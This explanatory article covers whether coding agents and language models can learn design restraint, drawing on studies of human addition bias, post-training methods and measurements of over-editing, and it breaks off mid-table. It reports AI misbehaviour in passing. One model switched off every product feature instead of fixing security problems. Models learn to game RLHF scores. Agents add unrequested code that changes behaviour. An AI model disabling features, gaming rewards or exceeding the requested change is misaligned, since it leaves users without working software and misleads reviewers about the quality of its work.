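# Can AI systems learn taste for restraint in design and engineering decisions?

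## What restraint in design means and how language models are trained

Restraint in design means adding only what a purpose needs, and removing, merging or declining the rest. Language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, now write a large share of new software and also draft other work, such as reports and page layouts. Whether they can learn restraint matters partly because people have to read and maintain what they produce. Another question is whether training can teach a model to judge when less is better, or only to produce less out of habit. Most of the evidence comes from programming, where a researcher can remove part of a program, run it again and see whether anything breaks.

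Suppose a small company tracks its expenses in an application, and someone there asks a language model to add an export button to the reports page. That page already has a menu that saves the current report as a spreadsheet file, and an older settings screen saves the same data with the dates in a different order. The model could write new code for the button, which would give the application a third export. It could merge the two exports into one piece of code and have the button run that. It could remove the export on the settings screen and make the menu easier to find. Or it could advise against the feature, tell the user where the menu is, and change nothing.

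Any of these can be right. If the company's accountant needs a file format that neither export produces, new code is the correct answer. If the user never noticed the menu, a sentence of directions is enough. Removing the old export is tidy, but it is a mistake if a script runs it every night. The request includes none of these facts, so the model has to look for them or ask.

### Agents, patches and tests

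A coding agent would handle such a request. Willison (2026), a software developer who blogs about the subject, uses the term for systems in which a language model repeatedly writes code and uses tools to compile, run or test it. The agent works in a repository, the collection of files that makes up a project. It reads and edits files, runs the program, checks the output and tries again. The lines it adds, changes or removes make up a patch. An agent or a person can submit a patch as a pull request, a proposal that the project's maintainers review and either merge or reject.

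A test suite is a set of small programs that each exercise part of the software and either pass or fail. One test might export a report with three expenses and check that the file has three rows. Tests cover the behaviour that somebody thought to check, and they rarely fail because of unnecessary code. *When Models Edit Too Much* (Zhu, Lim and Kan, 2026) describes a short function with a bug that a one-line change repairs. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 deleted five lines and inserted 60, including input checks and type conversions. Its repair and the one-line repair passed the same five tests.

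SWE-bench Verified, a widely used benchmark of 500 programming tasks from real Python projects, has a related gap. *Coding Agents Don't Know When to Act* (Gloaguen, Mündler and colleagues, 2026) explains that the benchmark's builders collected pull requests that maintainers had merged to resolve a reported problem, and kept those where at least one test failed before the change and passed after it. Every task therefore requires a code change, so the benchmark doesn't penalize an agent that never considers leaving the code alone.

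### Deleting, consolidating and declining

Deleting means removing code, a feature or an option that is no longer worth keeping. By older estimates, developers spend about half of their maintenance time working out what existing code does, so unneeded code wastes time whenever someone has to read past it. If the company in the example deletes the old export, its programmers also no longer have to run and repair the tests for it, and they have one fewer place to update when they add a currency field. *To Add Is Machine, To Delete Is Human* (Ebrahimi, Hasan and colleagues, 2026) describes how models often keep the old code and add a condition that bypasses it, instead of deleting it. Anyone reading the code then has to judge whether the project still needs both paths.

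Consolidating merges things that do the same job. Its main benefit is easier maintenance, because a programmer who corrects the date order once has corrected it for everyone. It also reduces testing, since one set of tests replaces two that overlap. It may not make the code easier to read, because a single export function with six options for reproducing everything the old functions did can be harder to follow than two plain ones. Consolidation also forces programmers to make a decision they could put off while the code was duplicated, in this case which date order to keep.

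If a team decides not to build a feature, nobody has to read, test or remove it. Programmers call this principle "You aren't gonna need it", and Fowler (2015) explains in *Yagni* what following it saves. He imagines an insurer whose programmers are adding prices for storm risk and consider adding piracy risk as well, which the business expects to need in six months. Building it early has a cost of build, which is wasted if the piracy risk disappears. It also delays the storm product by two months. Until piracy insurance goes on sale, the extra code complicates every other change, which Fowler calls the cost of carry. The team may also have to redo the feature once it understands the problem better, which is a cost of repair.

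Fowler estimates that a feature built before it is needed has at least a two-thirds chance of being unnecessary. He bases this on an analysis of Microsoft products in which only a third of features improved the metric they were designed to improve. The analysis is imperfect evidence for his estimate, since a feature can fail to improve its metric and still be useful to someone, but it does suggest that careful planners often guess wrong.

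All of this dates from a time when code was expensive to write. A feature once had to earn its development costs many times over, as Willison observes, and coding agents have dramatically cut the cost of typing the code. *The Cost YAGNI Was Never About* argues that the case for declining features still holds because the cost never lay in the typing. Kent Beck, who originated the slogan, published this restatement, which a language model wrote for other models to read. It argues that even when code is free, building early commits a project to a guess before the information arrives and moves spending ahead of the income that should pay for it.

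This is economic reasoning without data. Its strongest claim is that even a correct guess leaves the builder worse off, which holds only if building later takes little more work than building now. Fowler concedes that it sometimes takes much more, though he thinks such cases are rare. Beck seems right on the narrower point that making code easier to generate does nothing for the people who must understand it. Goel, Steenhoek and Hu (2026), in *How Much Do Coding Agents Over-Edit, and Why?*, cite earlier research that links larger changes to more defects and slower reviews. Handing maintenance to agents may not remove the burden either. *The Order Is the Guarantee* (2026), a paper on automated code deletion, argues that redundant code also multiplies the states that future agents must reason about.

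### Brevity, under-delivery and obedience

Restraint differs from brevity, which concerns only length. A patch that deletes 400 dead lines is long but may show excellent restraint. A one-line expression can be so dense that it takes ten minutes to decipher. Extra lines are also not always excessive. Goel and colleagues found that, in agents' patches on SWE-bench Verified, 61% of the edits beyond the demonstrably needed code were to test files, and a reviewer might welcome many of those edits.

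Pressure for brevity can even make a model perform worse. In April 2026 Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, added a line to the standing instructions of its coding agent, Claude Code, limiting text between actions to 25 words and final responses to 100 words unless the task required more. According to Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, one evaluation later showed a 3% drop with the line in place, and the company removed the line four days after adding it. The line restricted what the agent wrote to the user, not which features or code it added.

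Laziness, or under-delivery, means leaving undone something the purpose requires. It can look just like restraint if one counts only what is in the result. Willison (2026) relays an account from a game developer who asked OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra to fix the problems found in a security review. Everything stopped working because the model had switched off every feature in the product, marking each to be turned back on once the fixes were done. Less code was running, but the task was to make the features safe.

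Restraint also requires openness with the user. In *Claude's Constitution*, which describes the character Anthropic intends for its models, Askell and Carlsmith rule out doing a watered-down version of a task without telling the user, but they allow the model to decline part of a task if it makes clear that it is doing so. By that standard, a model shows restraint when it tells the company that it already has an export menu, but under-delivers if it adds a button that exports only the first page and calls the work finished.

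An agent may also hold back because a user told it to. This is useful, but it is weak evidence of judgement. Gloaguen and colleagues gave agents reports of bugs that developers had already fixed, and found that telling the agents to check first and abstain if nothing was wrong reduced needless edits. But when the earlier fix was faulty and the code still needed work, the same instruction made the agents more likely to leave it broken. The agents became more reluctant to edit, with no sign that they had become better at recognising when an edit was needed.

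### Taste

Telling them apart takes taste, the ability to judge whether less is better in cases that no written rule settles. *Every Trick in the Book* (Calçado, 2026), an essay by a software architect, treats taste as the ability to choose among known options in a particular context. A current model can describe every documented way to connect a program to a database, but picking the one that suits a particular application is difficult. Calçado describes agents going wrong in both directions. Some write a new solution because they missed the one that already exists four modules away. Others add layers of abstraction to a simple task to prepare for imagined future needs.

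He also insists that people develop taste through study and practice, and are not born with it. If so, there is no obvious reason training could not instil some of it in a model. But he proposes only that experienced engineers cultivate taste and write it down as instructions for their agents, which leaves most of the judgement with the engineers.

Written rules settle only some questions of restraint. Fowler does not apply the rule "Build nothing before you need it" to work that makes code easier to change, and he recommends small preparations that add almost no complexity, such as keeping error messages in one table so that they are easy to translate later. Askell and Carlsmith want models to read requests "neither too literally nor too liberally". Someone who asks for better flow in an essay probably does not want its content rewritten, and a model that notices a second bug while fixing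 the first should point it out but need not fix it.

Models delete too little in some cases and too much in others, and these errors do not cancel out. Ebrahimi and colleagues found that models often delete too little when the extent of a deletion is uncertain. When the researchers gave OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol the exact lines to remove, it still failed 19.5% of the tasks, mostly because it deleted past the boundary or added code. *How Low Can You Go?* (2025) recounts that people also overlook subtractive changes, so people are an imperfect standard. A fair test of taste has to include both cases where adding is right and cases where it is wrong, because otherwise a model that declines every addition would get full marks.

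### How training changes a model's behaviour

A language model first learns to predict the next fragment of text across a very large collection of writing. The resulting model can continue a document but makes a poor assistant. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025), a textbook on the later stages of training, shows such a model continuing a phrase about the president of the United States in 2006. The model names George W. Bush, then drifts into text about governors, gambling law and the calendar. Developers turn such a model into an assistant using several further methods, together called post-training.

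In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), developers show the model example requests with good answers, and training makes those answers more likely. The model learns whatever the examples have in common, so if nearly all of them answer a request by adding code, it learns to add code. Ebrahimi and colleagues suspect that such data contains few examples of deletion, and mixing some in reduced the problem in their small pilot.

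A reward model is a separate model trained on human raters' comparisons of pairs of answers. It learns to score each answer so that the difference between two scores predicts which answer raters would prefer. In the standard version, equal scores mean an even chance, and a two-point lead means raters should pick the higher-scoring answer about 88% of the time. The scores depend on the quality of the comparisons, and a rater who looks at two patches for a few minutes doesn't have to maintain either one, so the scores may not reflect how hard each patch is to maintain.

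Reinforcement learning (RL) trains a model on its own attempts. The model tries a task, often several times, something scores the attempts, and training makes the higher-scoring ones more likely. The score can come from a reward model, in which case the method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), or from an automatic check such as a test suite. Developers may add a penalty for the size of an edit, so that the smaller of two correct patches scores higher.

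Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains the language model directly on pairs of preferred and rejected answers, without a separate reward model. It raises the probability of the preferred answer relative to the rejected one, using a frozen copy of the starting model for comparison.

Developers usually combine several of these methods. *Rufus-Air* (Chang, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes the full sequence that a team at Amazon applied to an openly available model. The team began with SFT on about nine million examples. It then ran six stages of RL, for reasoning, coding, following instructions, general tool use, work as a coding agent, and search, and finished with RLHF. In the coding-agent stage, the reward came from running tests. The team left RLHF until last because its scores are the easiest to game. A model can learn to score well without doing what the scores were meant to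 measure.

Nothing in such a training sequence naturally rewards restraint. If the reward depends only on passing tests, the one-line repair and the 60-line one earn the same reward if both pass. If the tests check for a new export button, a model that correctly points to the existing menu fails them. Gloaguen and colleagues suspect that the tendency to edit comes from RL, where most tasks require a change. Their inference is plausible given the public training sets, but they did not test it by training a model differently.

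### Four meanings of "learning restraint"

Claims that a model has learned restraint can mean quite different things. In increasing order of difficulty:

1. **Restraint on instruction.** The model adds less when someone tells it to. Much of this exists already: when Zhu and colleagues asked models to keep as much of the original code as possible, the average excess shrank in all 50 of the model settings they tried.
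2. **Restraint by default in trained tasks.** The model holds back without a reminder, in work that closely resembles its training. A model trained to make minimal repairs to one kind of bug leaves the surrounding function alone when it meets that kind again.
3. **Restraint in new kinds of coding task.** A model trained on small repairs also merges duplicate functions, or questions a redundant export button.
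4. **Restraint as a trait across all work.** The same disposition appears when the model drafts a report, plans an event or lays out a form, without training in restraint on any of those.

Passing one step is weak evidence that a model will pass the next. Zhu and colleagues found that SFT made models overfit to the kinds of bug they had seen in training, while RL generalized better to unfamiliar kinds. This result goes beyond step two but only slightly into step three, because the new tasks were still repairs to short functions with a known small fix. Declining a feature requires judging what the user needs, which bug repair doesn't exercise.

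Step four has the least direct support, but there is an indirect argument for it. Askell and Carlsmith report Anthropic's understanding that training even narrow behaviour often has broad effects on how a model understands its own character. In their example, a model taught always to recommend professional help in emotional conversations, even when that does not serve the person, might come to see itself as something that cares more about covering itself than about the person. Training for small patches could similarly teach a model that doing less work is rewarded, and on a bug fix nobody could tell whether the model was showing restraint or avoiding work.

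## The tendency to add in people and in language models

Language models learn from text that people wrote, so they could pick up a human preference for adding. Psychologists call this preference addition bias, which means choosing to add where removing would work as well or better. *People systematically overlook subtractive changes* (Adams, Converse and colleagues, 2021) provides the main evidence for it in people, from a series of observations followed by eight experiments.

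### Experiments on people

The team first looked at whether people add or remove things when nothing steers them toward either. A new university president had asked for ideas on improving the institution. Of the 651 replies that clearly proposed adding or removing something, 70 (11%) proposed removing something. In a puzzle about making a pattern of coloured squares symmetrical, filling squares and erasing them took equal effort, and 20% of the people who favoured one method favoured erasing. Removal became common only when something plainly didn't belong, such as chocolate in a grilled cheese sandwich.

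These counts don't show that anyone made a mistake, since the puzzle had two equally good answers and the university may have needed new programmes. The team therefore designed experiments in which removing something was the better answer.

In one experiment, passers-by could earn a dollar by altering a Lego structure so that its roof would hold a masonry brick above a figurine. The roof rested on a single block at one corner and would tip under the brick's weight. Each added piece cost ten cents. Removing the corner block was free and let the roof sit flat on the layer below. 41% of people removed the block when the instructions mentioned only the price of adding pieces, and 61% did when the experimenter also said that removing pieces was free.

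In two further experiments, people listed every way they could think of to improve a miniature golf hole. A reminder that they could add things or take them away raised the share who listed at least one removal from 28% to 43%, but had no detectable effect on the share who listed an addition. In a later version, some people had to list ways to make the hole worse, and the reminder raised the share who listed a removal about as much in that group (28% to 50%) as among those improving the hole (21% to 48%).

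The other four experiments used a ten-by-ten grid that people had to make symmetrical in the fewest clicks. One quarter of the grid held extra green squares, and erasing them took fewer clicks than copying them into the other three quarters. Of the people who went straight to the puzzle, 49% erased the extra squares, compared with 63% of those who first did three practice grids without feedback. Mental load made people less likely to erase. Some people solved four grids while moving their heads in a circle, or while watching a stream of digits and pressing a key at every 5. They found the solution that involved erasing on 2.45 grids on average, compared with 2.76 for people with less to distract them. The difference is small, but it comes from more than 1,100 people.

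### Overlooking removal or undervaluing it

Adams and colleagues think that people search for additions first and stop once they find one that is good enough, so they never consider removing anything. In a commentary that Nature published alongside the study, two researchers at New York University's business school suggested that people also value removal less than addition when they do think of it. Cutting can look uncreative and can offend whoever built the thing or works in it. People may assume that an existing part is there for a reason. They may also hear a request for improvements as a request for additions, in which case the reminder works partly by making clear that removal is allowed.

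In Science News' *People add by default even when subtraction makes more sense*, Hal Arkes, a researcher on judgement who was not involved in the study, similarly says that leaders make friends by adding staff and money and suffer for cutting them. Product designers also tend to add. *Subtract to solve*, a 2025 pilot study of remedies for addition bias, connects this tendency with feature creep, the build-up of functions until a product becomes hard to use.

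The grid puzzles are the best evidence that people overlook removal rather than decide against it. Participants had no author to offend by removing green squares and no credit to gain by adding them, yet practice and distraction still changed how often they found the solution that removed squares. The Lego and golf results are more ambiguous, because telling people that removal is free or allowed could make them more willing to choose it as well as remind them of it. Adams and colleagues expected both processes to contribute to what people do outside the laboratory, which seems right.

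A reminder is enough for someone who did not think of removing anything, but someone who expects no thanks for removing things needs a different incentive. For a language model, the reminder is an instruction in the request, and changing the incentive means changing what training rewards.

### Replications and criticism

FORRT's atlas of replications lists one successful repeat of the study, by Fillon and colleagues in 2022, in its entry *People systematically overlook subtractive changes*. Their participants produced 1,155 ideas that added something and 297 that removed something, so about one in five ideas was a removal.

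*People overlook subtractive changes differently depending on age, culture, and task* (Juvrud, Myers and Nyström, 2024) reports mixed results from a smaller study of 58 adults in Sweden and the United States and 58 Swedish children aged nine or ten. On grids without a suggestive shape, the adults added and removed about equally, while the children added more than the adults. In the Lego task, purely additive solutions were no more common than purely subtractive ones, and a bias appeared only when the researchers counted people who did both as adders. Americans made up most of that group, while the Swedes mostly removed. With only 25 to 30 adults per country in each of these tasks, failing to find an effect is weak evidence that none exists, but the differences between groups are a reason to doubt that everyone adds by default to the same degree.

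Juvrud and colleagues also built a computer game in which players opened doors by putting blocks on a platform or taking them off. In the final room, either method worked, and players tended to use the one that had worked before. The preference was at least partly a habit that a few successful rounds could create.

In *More Instructions Make Fewer Subtractions*, Fischer, Winter and colleagues (2021) criticise the original materials. They point out that the instructions said "add or subtract" and never "subtract or add", that the Lego figurine drew attention away from the removable block, and that the grids began with more white squares than green. They also measured how closely the verbs in the instructions are associated with addition and subtraction in ordinary text. "Improve" scored 0.22 for addition and 0.03 for subtraction. Even "change" was more closely associated with addition (0.22)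 than with subtraction (0.16). On this view, the instructions favoured addition even when they didn't include a reminder.

Changing the word order made no difference in Juvrud and colleagues' Lego task, which weakens one of these objections. Fischer and colleagues concede that their objection to the grids can't explain why people removed things less often under mental load. People probably do have a bias toward adding, but its size depends heavily on the task and the wording.

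### Tests on language models

The main tests of addition bias in models use systems released between 2022 and 2024, which are now several generations old. Their percentages describe how chat models behaved then and are not reliable estimates for a model of late 2026.

Santagata and De Nobili (2024), in *More is More*, gave several models short problems with two valid answers. One was to turn "abb" into a palindrome by adding a letter ("abba") or removing one ("bb"). Meta's Llama 3.1 405B added a letter in 97.85% of the answers counted, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet did so every time. The researchers worded half the prompts as "remove or add", so word order can't explain the result. Familiarity might explain it, because "abba" is a common string and "bb" is not. When the letters were "abab", Llama's share of additions fell to about 67%, though Claude's stayed at 100%.

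Another problem described two Lego towers, five and four bricks high, and asked how to make them equal "using the fewest number of pieces". Claude 3.5 Sonnet added a brick in all 1,000 answers. The smaller Llama 3.1 70B removed one in 98% of its answers. Santagata and De Nobili treat both solutions as correct, but two towers of four use fewer pieces than two towers of five, so the Llama model may have followed the request more literally.

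Uhler, Jordan and colleagues (2026), in *Influence of solution efficiency and valence of instruction on additive and subtractive strategies*, gave the same tasks to people and to OpenAI's models. Their first study compared 588 people with 680 answers from GPT-4, and their second compared 751 people with 1,080 answers from GPT-4o. One task was to make a four-by-four grid, written out in text, symmetrical with as few changes as possible. The other was to edit a summary of a news article, with certain lengths forbidden so that the editor had to add or cut words. Across both tasks in the first study, people added in 57% of cases and GPT-4 in 71%. In the second study, the figures were 54% for people and 96% for GPT-4o.

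A high share of additions is not an error when adding works as well as removing. The better test of judgement is whether that share falls when removing takes less effort. Uhler and colleagues made removing easier by changing the grid's starting pattern and, in the text-editing task, by moving the forbidden lengths so that an editor could reach an allowed length by cutting six words or by adding at least 18.

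| Share of answers that added | Adding and removing equally cheap | Removing cheaper |
|---|---|---|
| Grid, first study: people | 66% | 29% |
| Grid, first study: GPT-4 | 54% | 69% |
| Summary, first study: people | 57% | 39% |
| Summary, first study: GPT-4 | 78% | 91% |
| Grid, second study: people | 69% | 40% |
| Grid, second study: GPT-4o | 96% | 96% |
| Summary, second study: people | 63% | 50% |
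| Summary, second study: GPT-4o | 99% | 94% |

People adjusted every time. GPT-4 moved in the wrong direction on both tasks, and GPT-4o adjusted only slightly, on the summary.

The GPT-4 figures are weak evidence because the model could hardly do the tasks. Fewer than 4% of its grid answers were symmetrical, and in most conditions fewer than a fifth of its summaries had a permitted length. Since it so rarely solved the problems, its answers can't be read as a choice between two solutions. The GPT-4o results are more solid because that model got 61% to 73% of the grids right when it drew the finished grid. Among correct answers, 95% of GPT-4o's solutions added squares, against 47% of people's, and its share barely changed when removing squares was more efficient. The human figures are also limited, because only 309 of 772 people's answers were usable in the second study's grid task.

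Models did remove things when the excess was obvious. Santagata and De Nobili tested them on a ham and cheese sandwich that also contained banana, chocolate or pineapple, and Llama 3.1 70B removed the odd ingredient every time without adding anything. GPT-3.5 Turbo usually removed the banana too, but in 63% of its answers it also suggested adding something new.

The models had more trouble with excess that built up gradually. When asked to improve a soup with five or 15 ingredients, Claude 3.5 Sonnet always suggested only additions, and with 30 ingredients it still did so 93% of the time. With 50, 87% of its answers suggested both adding and removing ingredients, and 11% suggested only removing them. Adding ingredients can make sense in a soup of five, but a soup of 50 probably doesn't need more.

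### The effect of the word "improve"

If the bias comes partly from language, the verb in a request should matter. The evidence from people conflicts. Adams and colleagues found that the reminder worked similarly whether people were trying to improve the golf hole or make it worse. Uhler and colleagues report that Fillon and colleagues found fewer removals among people who were trying to improve something.

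In their first study, Uhler and colleagues asked for the summary to be either "edited" or "improved". GPT-4 lengthened it 76% of the time for "edit" and 96% for "improve". People did so 65% and 73% of the time, a difference that could be due to chance. In the second study, they compared "change" with "improve" and repeated the verb four times. People lengthened the summary 48% of the time for "change" and 63% for "improve", while GPT-4o did so 93% and nearly 100% of the time. The verb made no reliable difference on the grids for either people or models.

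Wording is therefore only part of the cause. GPT-4o also added almost every time when the prompt used the neutral verb. And when Santagata and De Nobili asked models to improve their own summaries, GPT-3.5 Turbo shortened 98% of them and Claude 3.5 Sonnet shortened 59%, while Mistral 7B, a small model, lengthened 59%. The two studies started with different summaries, and a model that has just written a long summary has more to cut.

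### How the tendency could enter a model

Winter and colleagues (2023), summarised in the World Economic Forum's *English language pushes everyone*, found that "improve" is closer in meaning to "add" and "increase" than to "subtract" and "decrease". Words for adding are also more frequent than words for subtracting and appear in more positive contexts. The team then examined GPT-3, the predecessor of ChatGPT. According to Uhler and colleagues, GPT-3 rated "adding" as a more likely next word than "removing" after verbs of change, and the difference was larger after verbs of improvement. When asked about the word "add", GPT-3 replied that adding something usually makes things better, and gave sugar in coffee as an example.

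Researchers have measured the association in text, in one model's predictions and, with the summaries, in what later models did. They have not shown that the association in text causes the later models' behavior. Showing this would require training a model on text with a weaker association, and none of these studies trained a model.

A second route is the record of human work in the training data. A finished report contains the paragraphs its author kept but not the ones the author cut, so a model trained on finished documents sees many additions and few removals. Adams and colleagues make a related point about people, who mostly see designed objects after the designers have removed the obvious faults, and so get little practice at spotting what to remove. The training-data explanation is plausible, but Uhler and colleagues only list biased data, human annotation and developers' design choices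 as possible sources of the bias, and did not test them. The nearest thing to a test is a small deletion pilot by Ebrahimi and colleagues, which suggests that more examples can help but does not establish that a lack of them caused the problem.

Later training could strengthen the habit of adding or create it. Human raters often prefer longer answers, and researchers have found that rewarding a coding model only for correctness makes its edits larger. Uhler and colleagues, like Santagata and De Nobili, gave their psychological tests only to finished chat models, so the results can't separate the effects of later training from those of the original text. Running the grid and summary tasks on one model before and after each stage of training would check this more directly.

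Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 70B both learned from large amounts of English, yet they gave opposite answers to the question about the Lego towers. If the language alone determined the preference, they should have behaved more alike, so their disagreement is some reason to look for causes beyond the training text. Uhler and colleagues suggest, as hypotheses, fine-tuning models on examples where removing works well, or using direct preference optimization on pairs in which the smaller adequate change is preferred.

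## How much unneeded code agents write

Two studies from late 2026 directly measured excess code in working software, which is hard to judge from puzzles with coloured squares. Their results look contradictory. Zhu and colleagues put small bugs into working programs, compared each model's repair with the smallest one that would do, and found that every model changed more than it had to, on average. Goel and colleagues removed pieces of agents' finished patches one at a time, rerunning the tests each time, and found that most models left less unneeded code behind than human developers did.

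### Comparing an edit with the smallest repair

Zhu and colleagues started from 400 short Python problems with correct solutions and tests. They planted one or two faults in each solution, such as a reversed comparison or a list position off by one, and kept the faulty version if it failed the tests. The smallest intended repair is to undo the fault. Half of these repairs change a single token (a name, number, operator or bracket), and none changes more than two lines. The functions average about ten lines.

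To measure a repair, the researchers strip out comments and formatting, then count the tokens someone would have to insert, delete or replace to turn one version into the other. Dividing by the token count of the longer version gives a distance d between 0 and 1. If C is the faulty code, G the known repair and M the model's repair, the excess edit distance is

$$E(M) = d(M, C) - d(G, C)$$

Suppose the faulty function has 40 tokens and replacing one of them fixes it. The known repair has a distance of 1/40, or 0.025. A model replaces the same token but also inserts a 20-token check for empty input. Its version has 60 tokens and differs from the faulty one by 21, so its distance is 21/60, or 0.35, and the excess is 0.325. An excess of zero means the model's edit was the same size as the known repair.

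A short patch can still make code harder to follow, for example by adding branches inside branches. The researchers therefore also measure cognitive complexity, a standard score that rises with branching and nesting. They subtract the known repair's score from the model's to get the added cognitive complexity. They compute both measures only for repairs that pass the tests, so a model gets no credit for a small edit that doesn't work.

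### The spread across models

GPT-5.4 responded to the one-line bug with 60 new lines, some of which masked missing values and resampled a curve. Zhu and colleagues gave the same function to 20 models, five times each. Among the models whose five repairs all passed, the median patch ranged from two inserted lines to 60, so the fix evidently didn't require 60 lines.

The same spread appears across the full set of problems. These are some of the results for models with reasoning switched on, meaning that they work through the problem in text before answering:

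| Model | Repairs that passed | Excess edit distance | Added complexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 91% | 0.060 | 0.20 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 91% | 0.075 | 0.11 |
| Grok 4.3 | 86% | 0.097 | 0.09 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 86% | 0.145 | 0.50 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 76% | 0.265 | 0.92 |
| GPT-5.5 | 82% | 0.299 | 1.02 |
| GPT-5.4 | 72% | 0.395 | 2.31 |
| GPT-5 | 71% | 0.438 | 3.83 |

Opus 4.6 and GPT-5 are the extremes among the study's 50 model settings, which averaged 0.195. The models that fixed the most bugs also tended to make small edits, so restraint and correctness can go together. But the pass rate alone doesn't measure restraint. GPT-5.5 repaired 82% of the functions while making about four times as much excess change as Opus 4.7. Newer models are not reliably better. OpenAI's models improved from GPT-5 to GPT-5.5, while Claude Opus barely changed from 4.6 to 4.7.

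*Precise Debugging Benchmark* (Chai, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) also planted bugs in working programs and measured what share of a model's edits was needed to fix them. No frontier model scored above 72%, even when explicitly told to debug minimally.

With an ordinary request, reasoning slightly reduced the excess for most of the models that Zhu and colleagues compared with and without it. But with reasoning, Opus 4.7 edited very slightly more and GPT-5.5 added considerably more complexity. In a family of Qwen coding models from 0.5 to 32 billion parameters, larger models generally fixed more bugs, but the excess in their successful repairs rose from 0.108 at 14 billion to 0.127 at 32 billion.

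Difficulty doesn't fully explain the excess either. Faults in list slicing, where the code takes one item too many or too few, had the highest pass rate (87%) of the fault types most associated with over-editing, but also the largest excess (0.353). Zhu and colleagues suggest that models treat a one-token slip like this as a sign that the whole function is unsafe. This seems plausible. A short instruction to preserve the existing code reduces the excess, which fits their explanation and suggests that over-editing is more a habit than a missing skill.

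The wording of the standard request may have inflated these numbers. It ended with "Fix and complete my function", and a model could reasonably take "complete" as an invitation to add something.

### What the excess consists of

To find out what models add, Zhu and colleagues collected 10,000 repairs from five frontier models, of which 8,195 passed the tests. About a third of the passing repairs had no excess, and 530 had an excess of 0.5 or more. They used GPT-5.5 to sort those 530 into types, and a repair could belong to more than one.

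- **Defensive code (64%).** The model adds broad input checks, error handling or fallbacks. In one case the fix was to let a function accept numbers written as text, and GPT-5.5 also added support for several other input formats.
- **Rewriting the method (63%).** The model solves the task again from scratch instead of correcting the line that was wrong.
- **Changed behaviour (35%).** The repaired function returns, writes or modifies something different. One repair replaced a file that had one record per line with a single list, which could break any program that reads the old format.
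- **Extra features (24%).** A model asked to fix two numbers in a plotting function also added average lines, a legend and a grid.
- **Backup data (3%).** The model supplies a hard-coded substitute in case some resource is missing.

The exact shares are somewhat uncertain because GPT-5.5 designed the categories, applied them and wrote 213 of the 530 repairs. Without its own repairs, the share for defensive code falls to 53% and the share for rewriting rises to 70%. Five models that labelled a separate sample agreed well on most types but only moderately on changed behaviour, the type most likely to hurt a user.

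These are also the worst cases, and they make up about 6% of the successful repairs. Among moderately over-edited repairs, with an excess between 0.1 and 0.3, about a third contained extra defensive code and only 11% rewrote the method.

### Checking the measure against people

The distance between two strings of tokens might have little to do with what bothers a programmer, so Zhu and colleagues showed three developers 100 pairs of working repairs to the same faulty programs. The developers each had five to ten years of experience. Without knowing which model had written which repair, they chose which one in each pair was easier to review and which was more faithful to the original code.

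Where a majority of the developers preferred the same repair, excess edit distance matched their choice 95% of the time for ease of review and 97% for faithfulness. Added complexity matched it 73% and 69% of the time. The agreement on ease of review is more informative than the agreement on faithfulness, because a repair that changes fewer tokens is almost by definition closer to the original. The study is small, and the developers were acquaintances of the researchers.

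In a second check, one person examined 100 working repairs with a high excess and judged that 79 contained unnecessary edits, 17 were valid fixes that took a different route, and four were unclear. Excess edit distance counts any change beyond the size of the known repair as waste, so it penalises valid alternatives that take a larger edit, as it seems to have done with these 17.

### Removing each part and rerunning the tests

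Real projects rarely come with a known smallest repair. The developer's own patch is one solution among several and may contain excess of its own. Goel and colleagues get round this by testing each piece of a patch separately. They divide the patch into blocks of neighbouring changed lines, merging blocks that have no more than one unchanged line between them, and treat a new file as a single block. Then they undo one block, leave everything else in place and rerun the tests for the task. If the tests fail, the patch needed that block. The necessity precision of the patch is

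$$NP = \frac{\text{blocks whose removal makes the tests fail}}{\text{all blocks in the patch}}$$

In their worked example, a function that reads dates crashes on empty text when it should return nothing. The agent's patch has four blocks: the fix, a check on the input's type, a line that logs debugging information, and a renamed variable. Removing the fix makes the test fail, but removing any one of the other three doesn't, so the necessity precision is 1/4.

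Goel and colleagues applied this to 7,660 trajectories, the step-by-step records of an agent's work. Each ended in a patch that passed the task's tests. The agent was GitHub's Copilot command-line tool, running 18 different models. Of the trajectories, 6,728 came from SWE-bench Verified and 932 from DeepSWE, a set of 113 longer tasks in five programming languages. The researchers also graded the developers' patches for the same tasks.

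Tests that the agent writes have to be treated separately, because SWE-bench restores the test files before it grades a patch, so removing a new test can never cause a failure. Counting those tests as unneeded would mostly measure how many tests a model writes. Goel and colleagues therefore use the necessity precision of the code blocks alone as their main measure.

### Agents compared with developers

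On SWE-bench Verified, the median model changed fewer lines of code than the developer, with a ratio of 0.86. The ratio is 2.33 when all files are counted, but most of the extra edits are tests and documentation, and without test files it drops to 1.09. The 2.33 is also an uneven comparison because it counts the agents' tests but not the developer's.

At least some of the tests that agents add are useful. Goel and colleagues planted 1,962 small bugs in patched code and measured how many each set of tests caught. The agents' new tests caught 68%, compared with 46% for the existing tests in the same files and 77% for the benchmark's own tests for the task. The agents' tests also caught 102 bugs that the benchmark's tests missed.

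For code, necessity precision averaged 0.887 for agents and 0.864 for developers. Eleven of the 18 models left significantly less unneeded code than developers, and four showed no clear difference. The three that left more were all versions of Google's Gemini Flash. Models that solve the same share of tasks can still leave very different amounts of unneeded code. Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.7 Flash each solved about 81% of the tasks, but Sonnet left 0.34 unneeded blocks per task and Gemini left 1.23.

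The average of 0.887 makes the patches look cleaner than they are, because a successful patch with only one block of code scores 1 by definition. Of the agents' patches, 56% had only one block, as did half of the developers'. With the blocks from all patches pooled, about 26% of the agents' blocks and 33% of the developers' were unneeded. Among patches with at least two blocks, agents still scored slightly higher, averaging about 0.75 compared with 0.73 for developers.

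Goel and colleagues also traced each unneeded block to the step in which the agent wrote it. They found that 83% of the unneeded code came from the steps in which the agent wrote what it presented as its solution, and only 4% came from exploring or debugging. Agents mostly remove the code they write for experiments and debugging.

### A stricter check

A block may be useful even if the code passes the tests without it, because the tests may not cover what it does. A third of the blocks in the developers' accepted patches could also be removed without failing the tests, and it is unlikely that all of these were pointless. Goel and colleagues therefore had OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol write short scripts, called probes, that run the changed code with and without a given block and print the results. They ran the same probes on the developer's version.

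Under the stricter check, a block that the tests don't require still counts as needed if it makes the program behave as the developer's version does. This raises everyone's score, but it raises the developers' far more, and the average comparison reverses:

| A block counts as needed if removing it... | Agents | Developers |
|---|---|---|
| makes the task's tests fail | 0.887 | 0.864 |
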